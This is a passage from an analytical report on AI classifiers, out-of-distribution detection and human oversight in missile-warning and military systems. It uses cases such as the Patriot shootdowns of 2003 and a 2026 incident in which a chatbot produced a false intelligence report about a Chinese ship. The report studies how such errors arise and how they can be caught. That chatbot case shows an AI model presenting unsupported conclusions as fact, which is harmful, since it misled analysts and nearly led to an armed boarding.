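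Buying the system in pieces should make it easier to add an OOD detector later, but a change to one piece can alter the data that reach the detector. With a threshold calibrated on tracks from the old software, the detector might flag far too many or far too few tracks from the new software. Engineers would need a new calibration set after each major update and would have to wait for enough real launches to fill it.

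In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a more ambitious system, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that it is supposed to combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and to produce "confidence-scored alerts". It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts should work for analysts who take part in each decision, for people who only supervise, and for automated workflows that send alerts straight to a command-and-control system.

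Five seconds is fast enough for missile warning, since crews in Blair's schedule have about three minutes between the first detection and their first report. The confidence scores are a bigger problem, because networks in the laboratory tests were often confident about unfamiliar inputs, and Peck mentions no separate score for such inputs. An analyst who sees a low score can look at the raw data, but in an automated workflow someone has to decide beforehand what the next machine should do with it, and there may be nobody to refer it to.

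The request covers space and missile threats in general, and the finished system may never contribute to nuclear warning. But according to the request, existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", so the trouble new weapons cause was already known when it was written.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, a US system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has classified its targets automatically for decades. Engineers wrote its classification rules rather than training it on examples, but an aircraft that fits the wrong rule causes much the same problem as an unfamiliar input does for a trained model.

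On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. It found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United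 States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had concentrated on recognising threats in general and included little about spotting false alarms.

The crew could have abstained by holding fire. They had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if they had waited and the missile had been real, it could have destroyed the radar and killed them. That risk turned out to be very low, because Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, but the crew could not be sure of this in the first days of the war.

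Narrower criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile would have reduced the danger without requiring the crew to wait. The category was broad and, like a classifier with too few labels, included anything that descended towards the radar in roughly the right way. Under a narrower definition, the Tornado might have matched no missile category, and the display would have shown an unidentified aircraft.

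The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, so it worked largely automatically and the army trained crews to trust its software. In Iraq it faced few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a rate of one fatal mistake per million observations would produce two such mistakes in two million observations. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

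Crews still make this kind of mistake. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two Navy jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at them, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. One jet was destroyed after its crew ejected, and a missile nearly hit the other. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the previous months, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) notes, so the crew had good reason to start from a high prior probability of attack, and an ambiguous track was enough to convince them. A later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait may have been another Patriot error, but New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that anonymous sources blame a Kuwaiti fighter jet instead.

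### Radar filters and the balloon of 2023

Patriot detected an aircraft but misclassified it. NORAD missed balloons because its radars were set to filter out slow objects.

From late January 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across Alaska, Canada and the continental United States until a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD tracked this balloon, but its commander, General Glen VanHerck, admitted that it had not detected several earlier ones, and called this a "domain awareness gap". He later explained that the radars use "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter, and can also filter objects by altitude. These settings are probably part of why NORAD missed the earlier balloons. The Space Force's track filter similarly uses speed and altitude to limit what crews see.

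NORAD then adjusted the filters so that its radars would show slower and smaller objects. On 10, 11 and 12 February, US fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, Canada's Yukon territory and Lake Huron. Officials didn't know what they were and for several days called them "objects". On 16 February President Biden said that they were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions. The searches for debris ended without finding any.

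Abstention was possible both before and after the change. The original filters could have kept slow objects on a separate list for later checking instead of removing them. This would have required some attention, since birds and weather would have filled much of the list, but balloons move slowly enough to allow hours for it. After the change, NORAD's staff could have watched the three objects for longer. Officials decided against this mainly because the objects flew at altitudes where they might endanger airliners.

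The second half of the episode is more worrying for missile warning. Opening the filters let NORAD see more of the objects already in the sky, and nearly all the extra ones were presumably harmless. But people took the word "unidentified" more seriously that week because they remembered the Chinese balloon. Pilots flew past the objects and still couldn't identify them. A new detector that starts raising flags soon after a missed attack, or during a crisis, could provoke the same response to a far more dangerous kind of unknown.

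### An earthquake alert that nobody checked

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for the West Coast, sends alerts to the public without a human crew reviewing them first. When several seismic stations detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake, software estimates its position and size and sends out an alert before the stronger waves arrive. On 4 December 2025 the system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area displayed a warning before the Survey cancelled the alert soon afterwards.

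The software could have referred the event to a seismologist, but the referral would have been useless in a real earthquake. If people have ten seconds before the shaking starts and a seismologist needs a minute, referring a real earthquake is as bad as missing it. Using the symbols introduced earlier, with p now the probability of an earthquake, the expected cost of referral is at least p × C_M, which is also the expected cost of sending no alert. Referral is therefore never better than sending no alert, so the earlier rule for choosing without referral applies, and the system should send an alert if p is above C_F/(C_F + C_M). If missing an earthquake is 100 times as bad as a false alert, that threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A false alert does little harm if people only shelter under a table for a minute, though too many would teach them to ignore later alerts.

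This reasoning supports a fully automatic chain for earthquakes, but not for nuclear attack. The warning time for a nuclear attack is minutes instead of seconds, so a referral can still be useful, and a false alarm could do as much harm as the attack. Warnings to troops within range of short-range missiles are more like ShakeAlert, because taking cover unnecessarily does very little harm.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

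In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the claim was wrong and that an analyst had produced the report with the help of AI.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts CNN's finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when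 officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of its four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

It isn't known whether the manifest was unlike anything in the model's training data, or whether the first answer contained any doubts. Any doubts it contained could easily have been lost in the second step, when the analyst had the answer rewritten as a standard report. According to Schuler, the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. An OOD detector attached to the chatbot would not have helped if its flag had been lost in the rewrite. In missile warning, too, a flag has to stay attached to a track until it reaches the people who decide.

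The chatbot could have replied that the evidence did not identify the cargo, as the language models in Zhu and Pu's test should have done when the records fitted more than one cause. Abstaining would have done little harm, because a cargo ship takes days to reach port and analysts would have had time to check the manifest. They found the mistake when they looked at the original intelligence, much as the crews of 1979 and 1980 did by comparing the warning with the sensor data.

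Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that all this happened under direct human supervision. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying the systems' output. People did stop the operation, and the case is evidence that a person can catch an error by checking the source material but probably won't by reading only the summary.

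### What the Pentagon's rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) already requires some weapons to abstain. A weapon that can select or engage targets with some autonomy must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

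The rule does not explain how the weapon should detect its own failures. Leaving a permitted area is easy to detect, but a system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile with high confidence has nothing to trigger a stop. An OOD detector might provide that trigger in some cases. The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and monitoring to decide when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for more testing. Both requirements are sensible because a classifier will eventually encounter a new type of missile.

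The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't apply to a model that sorts tracks for a missile-warning crew, even though the model may influence a nuclear launch. It covers air-defence systems such as Patriot, but it doesn't require special review by senior officials for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or very large attacks. The exemption presumably exists because these systems must respond quickly, but the need for speed also left the Patriot crews of 2003 with little time to question the software.

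The directive was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and may soon change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* describes the memorandum as an order to speed up the use of AI that also removes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, so the revised directive may not be stricter.

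Specialists disagree about how much the new text should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would bring some sensor-fusion software under the rule on stopping or asking an operator. It would probably exclude a model that only warns, unless the Pentagon treated warning as part of the same process.

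### Fault detection and fail-safe reviews

Supporters of AI in warning systems point out that satellites and radars produce more data than crews can examine. Agahi argues that AI could help crews rule out false tracks and concentrate on credible threats. Supporters also worry about rivals, and officials say that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China, according to extracts from a CNN report in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

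Agahi also supports using AI to detect sensor faults, a task close to OOD detection, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The historical record only partly supports this argument, because the sensor itself was not broken in any of the five main incidents. A fault detector that checked only sensor readings would have found nothing wrong in 1979 or 1980, so it would also need to check the messages between command posts.

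One advantage of this kind of detector over a detector for new missiles is that engineers can test it by breaking equipment on purpose and counting the faults it catches.

Sceptics doubt that keeping a person in charge is enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-written assessments, or if AI has left them so little time to decide that they need AI to keep up. Developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand the models. The ship report fits this argument well, since a person was in charge at every step.

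The organisation, which works to reduce nuclear risks, calls for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe when a classifier receives a new kind of input.

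A review could answer several questions that the public accounts leave open, though it can't calculate how a warning system would respond to every possible attack. Reviewers with access to the Space Force's track filter could withhold all the data on one type of missile, retrain the filter and count how many of that missile's tracks it hides. They could insert a false message after the point where the sensor feeds meet, as happened by accident in 1979, and time how long the crew takes to notice. They could also follow a flagged track up the chain to see whether the report still includes the flag when it reaches a commander.

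## Experiments on people who receive a flag

When a classifier abstains, a person has to decide. Engineers often estimate how well this will work by taking decisions that people made on their own and using them for the cases where the model would have abstained. The estimate is valid only if people decide the same way when they know that a model has abstained. Experiments with online volunteers and with hospital clinicians found that this knowledge changes people's decisions.

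### Whether to show the model's guess

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model judged whether each photograph contained an animal, and deferred to a person when its score fell in a range where people were more reliable. The team recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. The model's own guess was right for half of these. What people saw beside the photograph varied:

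| Shown with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from averages in the paper.) People were 3.5 percentage points more accurate when they learned that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a difficult picture and looked harder. Seeing the model's guess lowered their accuracy.

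The guess did harm because the photographs the model got wrong also tended to be hard for people. When people couldn't see the guess, they correctly judged 66% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, no better than chance. Correct guesses therefore often matched what people already thought, while wrong guesses appeared when people were unsure. Compared with no message, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

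This suggests hiding the classifier's best guess for a flagged track, at least until the crew has recorded its own judgement. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly. The model deferred because its score was uncertain, not because a photograph was unlike its training data.

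### Clinicians who undertreated after an abstention

A later experiment in medicine found a less welcome effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the model's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction that the system withheld.

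The researchers used the correct diagnoses to make the system withhold every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which no real detector could do. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
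| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase, while the difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance.

All the clinicians in the abstention group had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a deferral to mean that there was nothing to treat. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the model did report came to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might have contributed, although one would then also expect more unneeded treatments.

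Missing a treatment that a patient needs resembles missing an attack. If a classifier reported a track's location and heading but not its type, the crew would see a similar display with one answer missing, and might take the omission to mean that the track was harmless. Engineers therefore need to measure the crew's errors with a flag on the screen, because measurements without one could underestimate the errors that referral causes.

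Training might help. Among clinicians who had already used decision-support software at work, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points after an abstention, compared with 13 points among the others. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Abstention is supposed to protect people from automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a well-known military example. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

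In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

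People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice. After adjusting for other differences, the chance was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those near the middle and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

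*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the source had been tested extensively (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the source was a person or a machine made little difference. A crew might likewise respond more sensibly to a flag if it knew how often the detector had been right in tests.

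The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a figure that is probably much too high. It counts anyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, and it seems to include people whose first answer was already right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it very likely included trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

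*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion, from two experiments with a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

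In that experiment, a participant who had doubts could safely decline to strike. A missile warning crew has no safe choice, because if it distrusts a correct report of attack, it may miss the attack. The finding about detail still supports the earlier suggestion that a flag should list the unusual measurements.

None of these military experiments tested errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. These errors are the greater danger with an OOD detector. A crew that expects flags on strange tracks may assume that an unflagged track is familiar, but even the best detectors miss many near-OOD inputs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a detector may therefore make crews less likely to notice what it misses.

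### When most flags are needless

A detector that raises too many needless flags could teach crews to ignore it. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), students worked on a demanding task while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. When only a quarter of the alarms were true, they ignored most of them, including most of the true ones. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people also responded more slowly to warnings that were less often right.

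Matching is a poor strategy even when most alarms are true. Suppose 75% are true, nobody can tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). In the earlier example with invented numbers, only about one flag in 1,250 came from an attack, so a crew that matched its effort to that share would examine almost none of the flags.

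Field studies are more encouraging. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same patient's visit. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over the months. If warning crews are similar, 15 flags during one raid would be worse than 15 spread over a month, and the software should group flags on similar tracks.

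*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 alerts of possible mid-air collisions, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and showed no sign of ignoring more of the true ones. They had often spotted the problem and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. False alerts probably do less harm to people who can watch the traffic for themselves, which is another reason to let a missile warning crew see the raw sensor data.

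A detector could also stay silent for months and then raise a flag at a critical moment. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) studied similar surprises in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presenting 18 airline pilots with emergencies such as stalls and engine failures in a flight simulator. The pilots handled these well in the form they had practised, but responded much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Crews would therefore need surprise flags in their exercises, on equipment kept well away from the live system, because exercise data caused a false attack warning at NORAD in 1979.

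### Information overload and the case for waiting

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 2 October 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems are already dangerous in a crisis because they can amplify blind spots in people's thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with a "firehose of information". An OOD flag adds one more piece of information. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained than when they had no AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4).

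A supporter of abstention can reply that a flag gives people a reason to wait and replaces a confident label that might have hurried them into a decision. This reply is persuasive if better evidence is coming and the flag does replace the label. If the display shows the flag alongside the label, a confidence score and several charts, the crew has more to read than before.

People also have to remember that they can wait. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, in which more people decided against a nuclear launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option. Many of those who chose it would otherwise have picked the launch with the fewest casualties. In related research by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues, more people chose a strike that would kill 100,000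 people when it was listed next to one that would kill two million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) examines the same effect.

These were surveys of the public, but policy professionals may be no more rational under pressure. In late 2021, Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt put Princeton students and Washington policy professionals through a virtual-reality simulation of an incoming nuclear strike. According to Princeton University, the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as US policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt (2025) published the transcripts as *Nuclear Biscuit*. Research on serving officers includes a survey experiment at two US war colleges, which Lushenko (2026) describes in *AI, trust, and the war room*. It measured what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, but stated trust is a weak guide to what someone would do with a few minutes to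 decide.

### Five ways to respond to a flag

No public experiment has tested how a nuclear warning crew responds to a flag. The participants in these studies were volunteers whose mistakes hurt nobody, and their rewards were small: £7 for the wildlife test, a $50 gift card for the clinicians and 0.1% of a course's marks for the cadets. Most also worked alone, whereas warning crews train together and talk to other command posts. The table therefore shows only what the experiments suggest. Its entries are based on a flag on a satellite track two minutes after launch and the long-flight schedule described earlier.

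| Response | Time available or needed | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for another sensor | At least eight minutes for ground radar | People may not consider waiting unless someone lists it as an option |
| Ask an analyst | Two minutes before the first report is due | Tell the analyst that the classifier abstained, and hide its guess |
| Pass up both readings | Seconds to send, longer to explain | Leaders may overlook an answer that is missing when others are present |
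| Treat as no attack | None | People may drift towards this without meaning to |
| Treat as an attack | None | Crews would probably stop doing so after many needless flags |

On a long flight, a crew could both ask an analyst and wait for radar. The analyst would have to be on the line already, since finding one could use up the two minutes. If the analyst could not settle the track's type, the crew would still have to report at minute four. They could leave the type open in the report and state when radar data should arrive. They should also state that the missing type is not evidence against an attack, since the clinicians' behavior suggests that recipients might otherwise treat it as such.

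Sending both readings up the chain of command makes most sense when two sensors disagree, because the disagreement is itself evidence, as it was in 1979. The measurements should be sent without the classifier's guess, because a guess could mislead a president as easily as it misled people looking for zebras. But a president who gets two conflicting readings and no explanation has to solve the same problem as the crew, with less time and less training.

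Commanders could order reversible preparations, as Strategic Air Command did in 1980, instead of treating every flag as harmless or every flag as an attack. This matters most when a missile's flight lasts only 15 minutes, because radar data may come too late. The crew would need to know in advance what to do if nobody can explain the flag in time, because the experiments give no reason to expect them to improvise well.

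## Risk calculations for a warning centre

How a crew responds to flags depends partly on how many it receives. The Space Force has published enough about its workload to estimate that number roughly, but not to estimate how often its software would miss a new kind of missile. Calculating how much an OOD detector would change the risk of nuclear war requires several numbers that nobody knows, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which of them matter most.

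### Eleven needless flags a day

Sodders gives the two figures at the top of this table. The others follow from them and from the assumptions in the last column.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Potential missile events a month | 6,500 | Published, as a minimum |
| False events for each real one | 1,200 | Published, approximate |
| Real events a month | About 5 | 6,500 / 1,201 |
| False events left for each real one after filtering | 240 | Assumes the track filter removes 80% in service, as it did in its trial |
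| Needless flags a month | 325 | Assumes the detector accepts 95% of familiar tracks and almost all tracks are familiar |
| Needless flags a day | 11 | 325 / 30 |

A crew could probably look at 11 flags a day, but almost none would be useful. Suppose a new type of missile flies once a year and the detector misses 60% of such launches, as detectors did in some of the harder photograph tests. The crew would then see, on average, 3,900 needless flags and 0.4 flags on the new missile each year, or one useful flag in about 9,750.

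Engineers could run the detector only on the tracks that the filter doesn't hide. If the detector still flagged 5% of them, needless flags would fall to about 65 a month, though the rate could be higher because the remaining tracks are probably odder. But the detector would never check a new missile that the filter had wrongly hidden.

They could also raise the threshold. To limit needless flags to one a month, the detector would have to accept 6,499 of every 6,500 familiar tracks, or about 99.985%. It would then also accept more unfamiliar tracks than its published FPR95 suggests. The next table estimates the increase, assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar tracks follow bell curves of equal width. The 12% column is an invented intermediate case. The 60% column is close to the 64% that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for the best ordinary classifier on their collection of labelling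 errors.

| Needless flags a month | Familiar tracks accepted | Missed if FPR95 is 1% | Missed if FPR95 is 12% | Missed if FPR95 is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 95% | 1% | 12% | 60% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 9% | 41% | 89% |
| 1 | 99.985% | 36% | 78% | 99% |

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and the bottom row depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where the assumption is least reliable. But reducing needless flags certainly increases the share of near-OOD missiles missed, and a detector set to raise only one needless flag a month could miss nearly all of them.

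Such a high threshold is also hard to set. With the conformal method described earlier, engineers would need at least 6,499 familiar calibration tracks before the detector could flag anything. A month's data would supply that many, but the single strangest track would then determine the threshold.

### What a perfect trial can prove

The track filter lost no real events in its trial of more than 100,000 tracks. The trial's mix of real and false tracks is unpublished, but if it matched the mix in the centre's normal work, about 83 of the tracks were real.

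If a filter loses a share p of real tracks, and the losses are independent, its chance of losing none in n tracks is (1 − p)^n. If a test loses none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For 83 tracks, the bound is about 3.5%. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and gives 3.6% here.

Medical researchers use this rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. The same question applies to the filter's trial, where a lost missile could be counted only if someone had already identified its track as real.

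The centre has about 65 real events a year, so a loss rate of 3.6% would mean losing two or three of them. A filter that lost one real event in 100 would still have a 43% chance of passing an 83-track trial without a loss. Much stronger claims need much more data:

| Real tracks tested, none lost | Upper bound on the loss rate | Time to collect them at 65 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% | 15 months |
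| 300 | 1% | 4.6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 46 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 460 years |

The trial may have been better than this, since the bound would be 0.006% if half its tracks were real. Collecting 50,000 real tracks would take 770 years at 65 a year. At six missiles a shift, the lower of Hayes's figures, it would take less than eight years if there are three shifts a day. Tracks from the same salvo are very similar, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 separate launches.

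*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If ten of the 83 real tracks came from submarine-launched missiles, the exact bound for those missiles would be 26%. For a type of missile that was not in the trial, n is zero and the bound is 100%, so a perfect score on known missiles puts no limit on how many of the new type the filter would lose.

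### Could engineers simply test for longer?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test software that may fail only once in a billion 10-hour flights. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

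Engineers sometimes try to shorten the testing by repairing each bug they find and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly:

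expected test time = R × K × t / P

R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in service, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the acceptable chance of failure during the mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, while software that receives one a month needs 16 days.

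A track classifier handles events fairly slowly, at 6,500 a month or about nine an hour. Suppose a centre wants to show that its classifier makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 years, during which it would process 78 million tracks. By the rule of three, the classifier would have to process 234 million test tracks without a serious error. At a tenth of a second each, this would take one computer about nine months.

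The main obstacle is getting enough tracks with known answers, not computing time. The centre would need 234 million of them, which is 3,000 years of its normal work. Almost all would have to come from a simulator, so the test would measure how reliable the classifier is on simulated tracks, but not how well the simulator represents a missile that nobody has seen.

Some specialists are more hopeful about measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A centre could reasonably hope to show that it loses fewer than 1% of known missiles, which would still be useful, but it couldn't show a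 loss rate of one in a million.

### From an odd event to a mistaken launch

An unfamiliar but harmless event can lead to a nuclear launch only if several things go wrong. A simple model multiplies their probabilities:

mistaken launches a year = N × m × a × s × h

- N is the number of unfamiliar harmless events a year.
- m is the chance that the detector does not flag the event.
- a is the chance that the classifier then calls it an attack.
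- s is the chance that a second kind of sensor seems to agree.
- h is the chance that people act on the warning by launching.

Each probability applies only to events that have passed the steps before it. The first row of the table uses invented values: N = 10, m = 0.6, a = 0.05, s = 0.001 and h = 0.1. Each later row changes one of them. Without a detector, m is 1.

| Inputs | Years between mistaken launches, no detector | With a detector |
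|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| Detector misses 99% (one needless flag a month) | 20,000 | 20,200 |
| Second sensor seems to agree in 1% of cases | 2,000 | 3,300 |
| People act in half of cases | 4,000 | 6,700 |
| A warning from one sensor is enough | 20 | 33 |

The inputs are invented, so only the ratios between the results are informative. A detector that misses 60% of unfamiliar events reduces this risk by at most 40%, even if people handle every flagged event correctly. If they made the same mistake on a quarter of the flagged events, the reduction would be 30%. Requiring a second sensor reduces the risk a thousandfold in this example.

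The detector's benefit is also easy to lose. If commanders trusted it enough to relax the comparison between sensors, and s rose from 0.1% to 0.17%, the risk would return to its original level. The same would happen if crews became more confident about tracks without a flag and h rose from 10% to 17%.

Even the 40% may be too optimistic, because m and a are probably linked. Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats that a network can represent an unfamiliar object with the features of a familiar one. An odd event represented with the features of a known missile would be more likely both to get the missile's label and to pass the detector. If the detector missed 80% of the events the classifier calls attacks, the risk would fall by only 20%.

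Tests can't easily establish s either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a hidden link makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably show no joint failures, and engineers may wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.

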